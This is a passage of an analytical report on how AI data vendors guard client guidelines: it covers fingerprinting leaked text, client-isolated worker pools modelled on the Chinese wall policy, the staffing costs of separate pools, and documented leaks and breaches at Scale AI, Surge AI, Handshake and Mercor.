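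Workers can defeat the scheme by comparing copies. Two workers will find about five places where their versions differ, and can choose either wording at each. Five places give 32 possible combinations, 30 of which match neither worker's copy. Because the vendor has used 1,000 of the 1,024 versions, there is about a 98% chance that such a combination matches the copy of an uninvolved colleague, whom the vendor would then accuse on what looks like perfect evidence.

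Varying the wording in more places helps. With 20 places there are over a million versions, so a mixture would match an innocent worker's copy only about once in 1,000 times, and the vendor would at least know that something was odd. With 60, a computer could test every pair of workers to see whether they could have made the leaked copy together. An innocent pair fits only if at least one of them has the leaked wording at every place. The chance is 3/4 at each place, or 0.75^60 for all 60. There are about 500,000 pairs, so the expected number of innocent pairs that fit is 0.016. A guilty worker paired with an innocent one may also fit, so the vendor should look for someone who appears in every matching pair. The pair test works only if the whole document leaks and no more than two people took part.

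### What the mathematics guarantees

In *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (1995), Dan Boneh and James Shaw asked what a vendor can guarantee against larger groups of colluders. They assumed that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ, because they don't notice marks that are the same in all their copies.

Even then, no scheme is perfect. Suppose three workers have differently worded copies, and a leaked copy has, at each place, the wording that at least two of them share. Any two of the workers could have made it by combining their copies. Where their copies agree, the leaked copy has the same wording, and where they differ, it matches one of them. No worker belongs to all three possible pairs, so accusing any one of them might be wrong.

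Boneh and Shaw therefore accepted a small chance of error, which the vendor chooses in advance. For a small workforce, they arranged the places in blocks so that, for instance, only worker 7's copy treats block 6 differently from block 7. The vendor shuffles all the places so that nobody can see which block a place belongs to. Colluders without worker 7 can't tell the two blocks apart, so each wording should turn up about equally often in both. If the rates clearly differ in the leaked copy, worker 7 helped make it.

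For larger workforces, this design can be combined with random codes. The number of places needed then grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of colluders, so preparing for twice as many colluders takes about 16 times as many places.

Gábor Tardos (2003) reduced this to the square in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, so that twice as many colluders take only four times as many places. The method goes like this:

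1. For each place, secretly pick a probability, usually close to 0 or 1.
2. Give each worker one of the two wordings at random with that probability. At most places, one wording is then common and the other rare.
3. When a copy leaks, score every worker against it. Sharing a rare wording with the leaked copy adds a lot to the score, sharing a common one adds little, and mismatches subtract.
4. Accuse anyone whose score passes a fixed threshold.

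An innocent worker's score averages zero, because the colluders made the leaked copy without knowing what was in that worker's version. The colluders' scores add up to much more than zero whatever they do, so at least one of them will very probably pass the threshold. Tardos's method is not guaranteed to catch them all, and it may catch none if more people collude than the vendor planned for.

With *n* workers, up to *c* colluders and a chance ε of accusing anyone innocent, the number of places is about

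100 × *c*² × ln(*n*/ε)

For 1,000 workers and a 0.1% chance of error, the code needs about 5,600 places for two colluders, 35,000 for five and 140,000 for ten. Later refinements cut the length by up to about 95% for large groups, but Tardos also proved that with any method it must grow with the square of the number of colluders.

A 43-page guide has perhaps 20,000 words, so even 5,600 places would require alternative wording at every fourth word. Codes like these are much better suited to images, audio and video, which have far more room for changes that nobody notices. For text, something like the 60-place scheme is more realistic, but it can't deal with ten colluders.

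Chatbots pose a bigger problem for text because they break the assumption that colluders will leave unchanged any wording their copies share. A leaker can ask a chatbot to rewrite the guidelines throughout. The rewritten copy would be almost as useful to a rival that buys stolen guidelines, but a journalist usually wants the exact words. Varied wording is therefore more likely to expose a worker who goes to the press than one who sells to a competitor.

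### Keeping the rules the same for everyone

Varying the wording of guidelines between workers can also damage the data. Swapping "for example" for "for instance" is safe, but even a long document contains few such pairs. If half the workers read that an answer "should" cite a source and the other half read that it "must", they will rate the same uncited answer differently. Even "a brief reply" and "a short reply" may differ slightly to a worker deciding whether four sentences are too many.

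The vendor can keep definitions, thresholds and examples identical in every copy and vary only the introductions and explanations, though these are the parts a leaker is most likely to leave out. Before the project starts, it can also have two groups label the same items from different versions and check that they agree as often as two groups with identical copies do.

If project managers edit the guidelines most days, software has to produce a thousand versions of each edit and record which worker had which version on which day. Workers also quote rules to each other in the project chat, and one will eventually ask why a quotation doesn't match their own copy.

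Marking copies by team instead of by person is simpler. Three places in the text with two variants each are enough to distinguish eight teams, and the vendor can repeat the pattern in every chapter so that a single page identifies the team. Teammates who compare copies will find no differences. The vendor can't identify an individual from the mark, but it can narrow its search to one team's logs.

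### OpenAI's leak-finding tool

OpenAI's security staff reportedly give news articles about the company's internal affairs to a special version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The tool finds the files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. In *Source*, the original report for The Information, Palazzolo writes that the tool compares news articles with access logs.

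The report relies on one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether the tool has ever caught anyone. The Decoder suggests that the tool may be based on an internal agent, recently presented by OpenAI's engineers, that answers employees' questions using company data. On 1 October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* covered the result of an internal investigation at the company. That result doesn't show that the tool worked, since investigators have many other ways to find out who shared something.

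The Decoder describes a search of employees' messages, not those of outside data workers. But a vendor could build something similar, because data projects also run on shared documents, chat channels and logs. Its usefulness would depend on what leaked. Cox saw both internal documents and real user prompts from Project Lily. If 3,000 people opened a guide because their job required it, the tool would return 3,000 names. A single task is much easier to trace, because work is split among workers and perhaps only three raters, a reviewer and a few managers ever open a given conversation.

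### Accusing the wrong person

Opening a file is weak evidence of leaking it. Investigators can narrow the list of suspects by comparing who opened the documents behind several leaks. Suppose a newspaper publishes three articles, each based on a different document, and 10% of 3,000 workers opened each document. If people opened them independently, about three innocent workers would have opened all three by chance. In practice there would be more, because reviewers and team leaders open nearly everything and so come up in almost every search.

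A test that looks very accurate can have the same problem. If a watermark check wrongly matches one innocent worker in 1,000, it will match about three innocent people on a project of 3,000. With one real leaker, that makes about four suspects, each with only a 25% chance of being guilty. This is why Tardos's formula includes the size of the workforce.

The account may also have been used by someone other than its registered owner, so if it was rented, investigators would be led to the wrong person. An AI tool makes such mistakes more dangerous if it names someone in a fluent explanation that is only a guess. An accusation can immediately end a freelancer's work. Mercor's listed penalties include reduced or reversed pay, removal from projects and suspension from the platform.

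Before imposing any of these, a vendor should have two independent kinds of evidence, such as a watermark and a record of unusual downloads, and should show the worker both and listen to the response. A lawyer should first check whether the disclosure was legally protected, because a search for a leaker can also expose someone who reported a danger to the authorities.

If the leaks are continuing and the material isn't too sensitive, the vendor can also give each of the four suspects a different version of the next update and see which one leaks. Two possible wordings in each of two places are enough to make four versions. Everyone else should get an unmarked fifth version, in case the leaker isn't one of the four.

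## Keeping each client's workers separate

A worker who moves straight from one lab's project to a rival's may still remember most of the first lab's guidelines. Watermarks and logs can help a vendor find someone who copied a document, but they are no use against what a worker remembers. The usual remedy is a client-isolated pool, a group of workers who serve one client and whom the vendor keeps off its rivals' projects.

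Vendors need such pools because competing labs use the same vendors. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), Mercor works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Foundation model companies supplied about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. When a Mercor project ends, the next one available may easily come from a competitor of the last client.

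### What isolation requires

Separating annotators by client isn't enough if the same people review work for several clients. In the Indian annotation firms that Wang and colleagues studied, one quality analyst typically checks every file from four or five annotators. A senior analyst then samples the results, and a project manager does the final check. A senior analyst who samples work for two clients sees both clients' work, even if no annotator does.

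| Level | What isolation requires | An easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Projects from one lab only | Borrowing people from another pool to meet a deadline |
| Reviewers | Separate reviewers, including senior ones | One senior reviewer covers all the medical projects |
| Managers | A manager for each lab, who can't search the others' files | Using one lab's rubric as a template for the next |
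| Chat channels | A workspace for each lab, open only to people on its current projects | Workers set up their own group elsewhere |
| Storage | Separate folders, databases and backups | Old project files stay open, as Scale AI's did |
| Credentials | Separate log-ins and software keys | One administrator's password opens everything |

Chat may be the hardest of these to control. Most of the Indian firms prohibited personal messaging apps for work, but annotators commonly set up WhatsApp groups anyway, and one annotator said her seniors were in the group too. The vendor can't remove workers from these groups when they change projects.

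### Separation and exclusivity

An isolated pool restricts only what someone does at one vendor. The same person could work for lab A through Mercor and lab B through Surge AI on the same day. Exclusivity goes further and forbids a worker from serving any rival through any vendor. OpenAI's professional services terms come close to this by restricting similar work for another AI lab at the same time.

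Exclusivity is a lot to ask of a freelancer who gets six hours of work a week. It can also make a contractor look more like an employee legally, and California generally voids contracts that stop people from working for a competitor after they leave. A vendor has more freedom to choose who works on its own projects. It therefore makes sense to require exclusivity only of the few people who see most of a project, such as managers and senior reviewers, and to pay them for it.

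### The Chinese wall model

Banks and consultancies had this problem long before data vendors did. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the financial industry's practice into a formal model. In its example, a market analyst with inside knowledge of one oil company can't advise that company's competitor but can still advise a bank.

The model puts all the files about one company into a "company dataset". It then groups the datasets of competing companies into a "conflict of interest class". Two rules control access:

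- **Read rule:** a person may open a company's files if they have already opened that company's files, or if they have never opened anything in its class.
- **Write rule:** a person may write to a company's files only if the read rule lets them open those files and they can't read any other company's confidential files.

The read rule depends on what a person has opened before, unlike a fixed security clearance. Brewer and Nash give the example of a manager who wants one employee to take over from a sick colleague. To judge whether that is safe, the manager needs to know what the employee has already opened as well as their current permissions.

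The model lets everyone see "sanitised" information, which has been disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. A vendor's general course on writing rubrics could qualify. Brewer and Nash assume that such disguises work. That is optimistic for guidelines, because workers can often tell from the wording which lab the guidelines came from.

### One worker, two labs and an insurer

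Suppose a vendor works for two rival labs, A and B, and for an insurer that wants its claims letters sorted. Lena, a lawyer, has just joined the vendor.

| What Lena tries, in order | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open lab A's guidelines | Allowed | She has opened nothing yet |
| Write a rubric for lab A | Allowed | She can't read any other client's files |
| Open the insurer's letters | Allowed | The insurer is in a different class |
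| Label the insurer's letters | Refused | She could copy lab A's material into the insurer's files |
| Write another rubric for lab A | Refused | She can now read the insurer's files |
| Open lab B's guidelines | Refused | Lab B is in the same class as lab A |

The fourth step matters when someone else joins the insurer's project. If that colleague also serves lab B, anything Lena copies into the insurer's files could reach lab B without either person breaking the read rule.

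But the fifth step would make the model unworkable for a data vendor, because Lena's job is writing, and opening a second client's files has stopped her from writing for either client. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that the write rule was very restrictive and proposed a version in which conflicts of interest change as information moves. A vendor could more simply give Lena a separate log-in for each client and block copying between them. The read rule would still have to apply to Lena herself rather than to each log-in, or she could open lab B's files with a third log-in.

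The vendor also has to decide which clients count as rivals. Mercor's fundraising material lists Citi as a customer, according to 茄子. A bank seems as unrelated to an AI lab as Lena's insurer does, but the vendor would have to reconsider if the bank started training a model for legal work.

### What Lena remembers

Suppose the vendor closes Lena's access to lab A's files, decides this is enough, and puts her on lab B's project. She writes a rubric that takes off more points for an invented citation than for clumsy prose, because lab A did. The write rule and the blocked clipboard don't prevent this, because she has copied no text.

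Because an access rule can't erase what she remembers, the read rule can only keep her out of lab B's project, which it does permanently. However, it is based only on what she opened on this vendor's computers. Brewer and Nash treat a new user as having no information, so someone who spent three years on lab B's projects at another vendor would start with a blank history.

Keeping workers off other clients' projects also wastes their ordinary skills. One annotator told Wang and colleagues that he had learned to look through a whole folder of images before tagging any, then check each image from side to side. His training hadn't covered this, and a vendor would probably hire him for it. Lena's legal skills would be just as useful to lab B, but she also knows lab A's scoring rules.

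Lab B also has a reason to keep a worker who has worked for lab A off its project. If lab A sued lab B over a trade secret, records showing that nobody on the project had worked for lab A would help lab B's defence.

### Moving a worker to another project

Vendors have to check for conflicts before a worker sees any project material, but they often staff projects in a hurry. A few days after Mercor cancelled Katya's first project, it offered her another. According to 科技迷M, the email arrived on a Sunday evening and scheduled the Zoom induction for 45 minutes after she signed the contract. A computer can search a worker's project history in that time, but a person would hardly have time to look into a doubtful case.

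The vendor therefore needs a permanent record of who opened which client's material, including reviewers and temporary replacements. Workers who join a project late need the same conflict check as everyone else. Some of the Indian firms added workers halfway through a project and skipped their training to save time, and a conflict check would be just as easy to skip.

Access should cover only the worker's own project and role, and end when the project does. When someone moves from lab A's project to lab B's, the vendor has to remove them from lab A's task queue, document folders, chat channels and mailing lists, and tell lab A to close any account on its own tools. A rule about closing leavers' accounts doesn't cover this worker, because they never leave the vendor. Access is also easy to overlook when a project is paused. Mercor paused Katya's first project for several days before cancelling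 it, and nobody needs the guidelines during a pause like that. Access could expire automatically two weeks after a worker's last task unless a manager renews it.

How long a worker should wait before joining a rival's project depends on how fast the information they remember goes out of date. If remembered guidelines lose half their value every three months, a quarter remains after six months and about 6% after a year. That rate is a guess, and a scoring method could stay useful longer than a list of one model's current faults.

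A long waiting period is hard on workers when nearly all the vendor's customers are rivals. A cardiologist who earns $200 an hour for six hours a week would lose $31,200 over six months. If the lab doesn't cover that loss, the cardiologist has a strong incentive to find work through another vendor, where the waiting period doesn't apply. Covering it could be worthwhile for the lab if the worker saw the whole set of rubrics. For people who rated a few hundred short replies, a month's wait or none seems more sensible.

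### Rented and shared accounts

All these checks are tied to an account, so they fail if several people share one account or one person has several. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market in accounts on Scale's Outlier platform. Pay differs by country, so people in low-wage countries buy or rent accounts that appear to belong to Europeans or Americans.

The reporters first posed as a Spaniard in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan number asked to open an Outlier account using the Spaniard's name, phone and identity card. He used a residential proxy, which sends a connection through an ordinary home so it looks local and is harder to detect than a VPN. He said he got ten such accounts a day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, so they didn't find out whether the last check would have caught him.

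They also tried to buy an account. They paid $70 and then another $30, but the seller demanded $50 more and never handed over the account. Many of the accounts on offer may therefore not exist.

The evidence for a market in rented accounts looks stronger. When the reporters advertised for people to work on an account in return for 40% of its earnings, six Kenyans replied. One said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half of its earnings. Another sent images of his work on an Italian account, including the proxy's address. A third said he managed a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Before the block, his team could have worked on several rivals' projects at once, and a conflict check would have shown the accounts as 40 people with separate histories.

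Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor passes an identity check and that it monitors behaviour for fraud. It didn't directly answer whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones doing the work. According to Business Insider's *AI training is booming*, internal documents show that Scale has fought duplicate accounts and VPN misuse for years and has barred users in some countries from projects.

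An audit for rented accounts can look for several that share a payout address or a computer, or for one that is active 20 hours a day. A more direct test is an unannounced video call in which the worker explains a task submitted the day before. An owner who rents out the account could show a genuine passport but would struggle to explain the task. Ten-minute calls with 300 workers would take 50 hours, so a vendor might call a random sample and everyone with access to the most sensitive material.

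Audits will sometimes wrongly flag workers, such as a couple who share a computer. *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, a petition, alleges that Outlier closed hundreds of legitimate workers' accounts without explanation or appeal and kept their earnings. Whether or not the allegation is true, workers who expect such treatment have little reason to disclose a shared computer or a second job. A vendor should let workers appeal, and should pay them for acceptable work while the appeal is pending.

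### People who work through several vendors

Vendors can't see their competitors' records. They can ask workers where else they have worked, but codenames hide which clients the work was for. Katya, for example, couldn't have told a second vendor whether she had worked for its client's rival. The second vendor may also not want to name its client to her.

Workers could instead tell a new vendor the name of their previous vendor, the dates and the kind of work, such as "rated chatbot conversations for Mercor, March to May". The new vendor could then keep them off similar projects for a while. Their earlier NDA would have to allow this disclosure. The new vendor would also treat some workers as having a conflict even though both projects were for the same lab.

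A lab that uses several vendors can do some of the checking itself by comparing their staff lists. Someone who appears on two lists may have twice the intended share of a split dataset. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in 2025 that the company works with many data vendors (Fortune, 2025). But a lab can't see who works for its rivals. A neutral company could match coded identity numbers across vendors, but competing vendors would have to agree, and privacy law might not allow it.

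### What vendors have told their customers

In June 2025 Meta, a Scale customer since 2019, bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, went to work for Meta and kept a seat on Scale's board. The deal left other labs that used Scale with a vendor nearly half-owned by a rival.

Within days, Scale responded in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025). It said that it kept "each customer's data and operations securely isolated" and would not give Meta access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. It also said that Scale's founder would have no part in daily operations and that directors would withdraw from matters where they had a conflict. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, said that Meta had no preferential access to anything (Bloomberg, *Scale AI CEO Stresses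 Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025).

Friar said that OpenAI would continue to work with Scale, but Data Phoenix reported that OpenAI and Google were dropping it. Their caution is understandable even if Scale kept every promise. Lennon and Levinson don't say whether the same freelancer or reviewer could work for both Meta and a competitor. Scale's founder had also run the company while it served Meta's rivals, so he presumably knew a good deal about what they were buying, and he would still know it even if he stayed out of board discussions about Google.

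EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reported in December 2026 that the founders of Scale and a smaller competitor, Micro1, had criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it has such customers, said they account for under 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

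Separate worker pools would keep the same expert from writing for both OpenAI and a Chinese lab. They wouldn't stop Mercor from selling both labs similar data written by different experts, perhaps under a manager who has learned what works. A lab that objects needs a contract term limiting what the vendor may sell and to whom.

### What separate pools cost in staff

A vendor serving five competing labs needs at least five people in every specialty, because under the read rule nobody can work for two of them. Brewer and Nash prove this minimum and point out that the vendor may need more people if workers can choose their projects freely. If all the vendor's Finnish speakers join the best-paying lab's project first, none can work for the other four labs, however many Finnish speakers the vendor has.

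Beyond the minimum, separate pools need more spare workers. Call the average number of workers busy at once the load. If 100 tasks arrive every hour and each takes four hours, the load is 400. Exactly 400 workers wouldn't be enough, because some hours bring more tasks than others. When tasks arrive at random, the typical variation in the number of busy workers is about the square root of the load. A common staffing rule is therefore

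staff = load + *b* × √load

where a larger *b* means that fewer tasks have to wait. With *b* = 1, one shared pool needs 400 + 20 = 420 workers. Four isolated pools with a load of 100 each need 4 × (100 + 10) = 440. The total work hasn't changed, but the spare capacity has doubled from 20 to 40. With *k* equal pools, it grows by a factor of √*k*.

| Total load | One shared pool | Four isolated pools | Increase in staff |
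|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 420 | 440 | 5% |
| 100 | 110 | 120 | 9% |
| 16 | 20 | 24 | 20% |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 33% |

The rule assumes that tasks arrive independently at a steady average rate, that anyone in a pool can do any of its tasks, and that the four labs' needs are equal and unrelated. It also allows some delay. With *b* = 1, roughly 22% of tasks in the large pools and a third in the smallest have to wait for a free worker.

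Real projects start and stop in blocks, as Katya's did, which makes isolation more expensive. If workers come and go in blocks of 25, the typical variation in demand is five times as large, so the shared pool needs about 500 people and the isolated pools need about 600 in total. But if all four labs want extra people in the same weeks, perhaps before competing releases, isolation costs almost nothing extra.

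Employing 5% more general annotators is affordable, though not trivial. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors and had a gross margin of 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If it had to spend 5% more on contractors to keep some of them waiting for work, it would lose about a tenth of its gross profit.

Scarce experts cost more to isolate because their pools are small. In the bottom row, isolation requires the equivalent of two more full-time cardiologists. If each cardiologist works only six hours a week, the vendor has to recruit about 13 more.

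Vendors usually don't pay freelancers to wait, so the freelancers bear much of this cost. Each cardiologist would spend a third of their available time without work in a shared pool of six, and half in one of four isolated pools of two. Many would fill those hours by working for another vendor, possibly on the rival's project that the isolated pool was meant to keep them off.

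## Leaks on record and what they show about the controls

Nearly all of the best-known leaks involve files, and none involves a freelancer using one lab's rubric from memory on a rival's project. In four of the eight cases with enough public detail to compare, a vendor put a document online and let anyone with the link open it.

### Scale AI's open documents

In June 2025, Business Insider found 85 public Google Docs from Scale AI's work for its clients. At least seven were manuals that Google had marked confidential, and TechRepublic notes that material from Meta and xAI was also public. The files exposed workers' personal data, including private emails.

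Scale gave projects codenames, anonymised some of the files, and promised in its standard contract to give confidential information only to people who needed it. But an open link works like a single password that everyone on the project shares. Scale couldn't revoke one person's access without changing the link for everybody, so people could still open documents after their projects ended. They could also forward the link to someone who had never signed an NDA.

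Named log-ins would have stopped this. Contractors told Business Insider that individual permissions would have slowed the work. That is plausible if a manager has to approve each person by hand, but an administrator can usually give access to a whole group at once. If the group is linked to the project's staff list, software can add new workers and remove those who leave within minutes.

TechRepublic reported that strangers could edit some of the files, which could be worse for the lab than strangers reading them. Someone could change "prefer the shorter reply" to "prefer the longer reply", and workers would follow the new rule until a manager noticed. No such change has been reported.

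Scale began restricting its documents after the report, according to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025). The dates indicate that the leak did not cause OpenAI's split from Scale. TechRepublic covered the open documents on 25 June, six days after Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson confirming the split. OpenAI had been winding down the work, and Scale supplied only a small part of OpenAI's data.

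The harm to Google is hard to judge. The manuals covered weaknesses of Bard, a name Google dropped in February 2024, 16 months before the leak was reported. If guidelines lose half their value every three months (the guess used earlier for what workers remember), only about 2% of the value was left by then. But the date the links first became open isn't public, so a rival may have read the manuals while they were still current.

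### Surge AI, three weeks later

Other vendors should have taken the Scale story as a warning, but in mid-July 2025 Inc. found an 83-page set of Surge AI guidelines, "Updated Safety Guidance," in a public Google Doc.

In the leaked document, Surge sets out which requests a chatbot should refuse. For example, a chatbot may explain in general terms how people break into office buildings, but should refuse a user who asks "how do I break into an office building?" It must never give medical advice. Workers should mark a conversation "Unrelated to Safety" if it includes claims that AI will take over the world. A competitor would probably learn more from the introduction, because it shows how a developer's policy was changing. Surge explains there that most of the changes allow chatbots to do more than before.

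Surge took the document down when Inc. asked about it. A spokesperson called it "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". Neither description fits well. Surge had last updated the document on 16 July 2024, a year before the report, and the introduction includes advice for when you "find yourself marking things as unsafe" too often, which sounds like an instruction to workers.

Surge had rightly left the client's name out of the document, so a rival reading the rules would have had to guess whose they were. Futurism also covered the document and mentioned Claude as a model that Surge's contractors help to train, but neither outlet identified the lab behind these rules.

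Within a week, Business Insider reported on the list of websites from Surge's Anthropic project. Surge had stored the list in an open Google Drive folder, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, and took it offline after the report. The list named the 120 or so permitted sites and more than 50 that workers had to avoid, including The Wall Street Journal, Stanford University and the publisher Wiley.

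The list was more awkward for Anthropic legally than competitively, since a competitor would gain little from learning that Harvard and the Mayo Clinic are good sources. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar, whose main websites were on the permitted list, told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic to use their data for training, according to infoDOCKET. Tom's Guide suggests that Surge barred the other sites because of licensing or copyright concerns. If so, a plaintiff could use the list to argue that someone on the project had considered copyright and then allowed other restricted sites.

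Anthropic didn't know about the list, so it couldn't have checked whether the link was open. It could have required Surge to turn off public links company-wide, which administrators of most document services can do with one setting. That setting also covers documents everybody has forgotten.

A lab that brings the work in-house can make the same kind of mistake. In April 2026 Meta launched the Model Capability Initiative, which collected detailed records of employees' activity at work to improve Meta's AI systems. By late June Meta had paused the project because the data had become visible to the whole company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026).

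### The Stagecraft spreadsheet

Nine months after the Scale report, Business Insider obtained dozens of pages of documents from Stagecraft, OpenAI's project at Handshake. They included training guides and the 439-row spreadsheet of occupations, which anyone with the link could read.

The spreadsheet also contained hundreds of contractors' personal email addresses. A rival vendor that found it would have learned which occupations OpenAI was paying for and who was already working on the project. A criminal could have emailed the contractors, posing as Handshake, and asked them to log in to a fake site. The contractors didn't need each other's addresses to write prompts, so Handshake could have removed that risk by deleting the email column.

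A named log-in would have closed the link, but it wouldn't have stopped the contractor who described the project to Business Insider, including its pay and size. A month earlier, Business Insider had reported that some contractors on Handshake's OpenAI projects said Handshake had refused to pay them up to several thousand dollars each after accusing them of breaking platform rules. Handshake's support staff told one of them that there was no appeal. Nothing shows that this dispute led to the leak, but such a grievance can spread discontent among workers. Neither Handshake nor OpenAI responded to Business Insider's questions about the project.

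### What Mercor has confirmed

The Mercor breach of March 2026 is the only one of the eight cases in which an outsider broke in. A hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that developers use to connect their applications to AI services. The code collected passwords, software keys and other credentials from the systems that installed it.

Two versions of the library carried the code, and both were available for about 40 minutes, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Nolan reported only that developers found and removed it within hours. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected workers, dates the intruder's access to the company's systems to 24–30 March. The brief exposure led to about six days of access because removing a malicious version doesn't cancel the credentials it has already stolen.

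(ComplianceHub.Wiki dates the malicious versions to 27 March. That can't be right if Mercor's dates are, since the intruder would have arrived three days before the code existed. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page from a law firm that is suing Mercor, also gives 24 March.)

Mercor published its findings on 25 June. Much of what people say about the breach comes from other sources, mainly the workers who sued and Lapsus$, an extortion gang that says it took Mercor's data.

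| | What Mercor has confirmed | What the attackers or plaintiffs claim |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | The intruder downloaded data; Mercor gives no total | About four terabytes |
| Workers | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million had sensitive information affected | More than 40,000 people, with Social Security numbers, passports, recorded interviews and facial data |
| Labs' projects | "Very limited" impact on customer information | Internal Slack messages, tickets and source code |
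| Screenshots of workers' computers | Not mentioned | Among the stolen data |
| Security beforehand | Company-wide measures; quick detection | No multi-factor authentication, encryption or monitoring |

The two columns conflict less than they seem to, because 40,000 people are 0.8% of five million, which Mercor could fairly call a very limited subset. The plaintiffs also disagree about the number, since HR Dive describes a proposed class of "over 100" people.

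The four-terabyte figure is more doubtful, because Lapsus$ was auctioning the data and had a reason to exaggerate. The samples it published appeared to include Slack data, tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. They suggest that Lapsus$ had some data, but give little indication of how much.

Hausfeld breaks down the allegedly stolen data by size: about 3 terabytes of video and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, and 211 gigabytes of candidate records. If this is accurate, video of workers and their identity documents made up almost three-quarters of the total. The rest could still include many of the labs' confidential documents, because text takes up little space. A 43-page guide takes up perhaps a tenth of a megabyte, so 939 gigabytes could hold millions of them.

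### What would have stopped the intruder

NDAs, codenames and separate worker pools do not stop someone who has the vendor's passwords. Gill v. Mercor, one of the first lawsuits, alleges that Mercor lacked multi-factor authentication, encryption, limits on who could see personal information, monitoring, and regular password changes, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Mercor denies the plaintiffs' allegations. Even if Mercor lacked all of these controls, some would have helped much more than others.

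Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity when a person logs in. A software key normally works without one, because one program uses it to connect to another. Encryption protects data on a stolen disk, but not data in a system that decrypts it for anyone with a valid key. Routine password changes are mostly too infrequent to help. If Mercor had replaced every key once a month, the chance of a replacement falling within a given six-day period would have been only about 20%.

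A short delay before installing updates would probably have worked best. If Mercor's systems had accepted only library versions that were at least a day old, they would not have installed one that was available for 40 minutes. Security fixes would also arrive a day late, so someone needs the power to let urgent ones through.

Once LiteLLM's developers announced the problem, the next best defence was to immediately cancel every key that LiteLLM could have reached. Monitoring might also have helped. Copying four terabytes in six days requires a continuous transfer of about 8 megabytes a second. Mercor stores a lot of video, so it may routinely move that much data, but an alert on an unfamiliar destination could still have caught the copying.

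In its June update, Mercor (2026) says its fixes include auditing the outside software it depends on, regularly replacing credentials, tightening network controls and monitoring around the clock. This suggests it did less of these things before March, though a company would probably publish a similar list after any breach.

In the update, Mercor says the impact on customers was limited because many of them use their own platforms. If a lab keeps its tasks and answers on its own servers, someone who breaks into the vendor can't simply copy the database. This is some of the best evidence in any of the cases that a control worked, but it comes from the company with the most reason to play down the damage, and it applies only to "many" customers. If the plaintiffs are right about the screenshots, some of them may also show tasks that a lab had kept on its own platform.

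### What the breach cost Mercor

In early April, Mercor emailed its workers about an incident, but it did not tell those affected which of their data the intruder had taken until 25 June, 87 days after the access ended. It offered them two years of credit monitoring.

The lawsuits came much faster. Workers filed at least three on 1 April, the day after Mercor confirmed the breach, and at least seven class actions had been filed within weeks, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*. The broadest, White and Beltran v. Mercor, also names the maker of LiteLLM and the compliance firm Delve. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor's monitoring software captured other companies' source code and legal correspondence from workers' screens, and that Mercor passed captured data to unnamed labs for training. Mercor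 calls the claims against it speculative and says it complies with the law.

These cases may not cost Mercor much. ComplianceHub.Wiki cites a Cornerstone Research survey of settlements from 2018 to 2021, in which typical payments were $1 to $5 per class member, or $40,000 to $200,000 for 40,000 people. ComplianceHub.Wiki says Mercor could pay more because the data is so sensitive, but even 50 times the upper figure would be only $10 million.

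Losing a client the size of Meta is more serious. Meta paused its work with Mercor within days of the breach becoming public. It later said it had ended the work as part of its security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, also wrote on 10 July that Mercor had lost Meta as a client because of the breach. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's own update, in which the company said "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. Perhaps Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab, or no longer counted it as a customer.

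Investors remained interested in Mercor after the breach. Dina reported that it was in talks at a valuation of $20 billion, double the previous figure. A breach would do more damage to a smaller vendor if the customer that left was its main one, so this valuation alone doesn't show that vendors in general can withstand a breach.

### Documents that people passed on

In January 2026, WIRED obtained records of another project that OpenAI ran with Handshake. OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from their past and current jobs. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, OpenAI wanted actual documents, spreadsheets, presentations and code. Each had to come with the request that prompted it, such as a manager's instruction.

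How the records reached WIRED isn't public, so it isn't clear which control failed. An insider seems the most likely source, but given how Handshake handled the Stagecraft spreadsheet, an open link is also possible. A rival could learn from the records that OpenAI wanted examples of complex office work that takes people a long time, and what format it wanted them in.

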